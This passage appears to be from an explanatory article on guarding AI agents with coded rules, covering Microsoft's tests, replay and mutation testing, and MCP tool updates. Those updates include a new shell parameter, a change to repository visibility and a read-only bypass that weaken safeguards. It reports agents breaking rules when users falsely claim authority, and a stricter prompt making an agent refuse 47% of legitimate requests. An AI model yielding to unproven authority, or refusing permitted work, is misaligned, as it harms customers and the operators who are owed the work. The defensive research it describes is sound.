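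Microsoft found the gap by having software generate test conversations from the general requirement instead of from a list of known risks. It then compared two fixes on the same 72 prompts. A stronger warning in the agent's prompt reduced violations from 8% to 6%, while a single coded rule that applied to every service reduced them to zero. Neither fix blocked legitimate work. These percentages represent only a handful of cases, but the result is unsurprising because each customer record has a risk-tier field that code can read.

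The part of the rule that Microsoft prints still uses negative control. It blocks records whose tier is "high_net_worth", "vip" or "restricted", and it treats a record without a tier as "standard". A record with no tier, or with a new tier that nobody had added to the list, would get through. The tests wouldn't have shown a problem, because every service in the demonstration supplies a tier.

In the second failure, people pressured the agent by claiming authority they hadn't proved. Their requests were otherwise normal, and no field distinguished them from legitimate ones. Microsoft tried a stricter prompt and a classifier on 120 new cases, and each eliminated the violations. The agent mishandled 47% of legitimate requests with the stricter prompt, for example by refusing them, compared with 27% both with the classifier and before either fix.

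That is still more than a quarter of legitimate requests. The bank might do better to create the missing field, for example by having managers record their approvals where a gate can check them. The classifier would then handle only requests for which the bank keeps no such record.

### Testing rules as they change

Because coded rules are repeatable, a company can try them on old conversations before using them. *NOMOS* does this by replaying recordings of the agent working without a gate. It flags any rule that would have refused at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful conversations, which is how the researchers caught the payment rule. The cabin rule didn't reach that threshold, so a person would have had to read individual refusals to find it. Similarly, the researchers in the airline study found the baggage gate's false blocks only when they checked each gate separately.

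Microsoft recommends choosing the test cases before comparing solutions, including some legitimate requests, and rerunning them whenever the agent changes. Ravindran and Deochake suggest mutation tests, in which a developer deliberately breaks a rule to see whether any test fails. If the shop changed 30 days to 300 and every test still passed, it would know it had no test for refunds on old orders. Ravindran and Deochake also recommend having other people write some of the scenarios, which might have exposed the cabin mistake, since it was in both the rule and its checker.

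Tools also change after someone has written the rules. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets outside servers offer tools to an agent. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that, since the first version, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in its sample of MCP servers and removed another 22.1%.

A tool update can make a rule ineffective even though the agent's existing calls still work. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes a server called Desktop Commander, whose execute_command tool accepted a command and a time limit. The next version added a "shell" parameter, which selects the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, but a rule written for one interpreter no longer determined what the agent could run.

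Ameur and colleagues examined 604 releases of 39 servers. They found 580 changes to a tool's accepted input that kept all old calls valid, and 412 of these let in new values or fields. At least 76 of them, mostly on a handful of servers, affected an argument that matters for security, such as where data goes. The researchers also surveyed eight programs that connect to such servers or scan them and found none that asks for approval again after a change like this, though they couldn't tell for two.

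They propose asking again only when an update lets in something new. The table shows how often each approach would have interrupted someone.

| When to ask for approval again | Requests for approval |
|---|---|
| After any change to a tool's accepted input | 1,197 |
| When the update lets in new values or fields | 645 |
| Only when old calls stop working | 617 |

The last two numbers are close, but the requests concern different updates. The last approach misses the "shell" argument and generates requests about updates that only make a tool stricter.

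As another safeguard, a gate can block any argument that no rule mentions, such as an optional payout_account that an update adds to issue_refund. Ordinary refunds would continue because the old calls remain valid, but the shop could not use the new feature until someone wrote a condition for it.

Some changes in a tool's behavior don't appear in its arguments. According to *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), a request to GitHub's MCP server that specifies only a name for a new repository creates a public one in version 1.3.0 and a private one in version 1.4.0. A company that went back to the older version could publish its code by accident. A condition requiring "private: true" in the call gives the same result in both versions.

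DBHub, a database server, is harder to guard against. In version 0.22.2, a call could change a database even in read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 rejects the same call. The tool's description is identical in both versions, so comparing descriptions can't reveal the difference. The company has to connect each new version to a test database, try a forbidden change and see whether the data changes.
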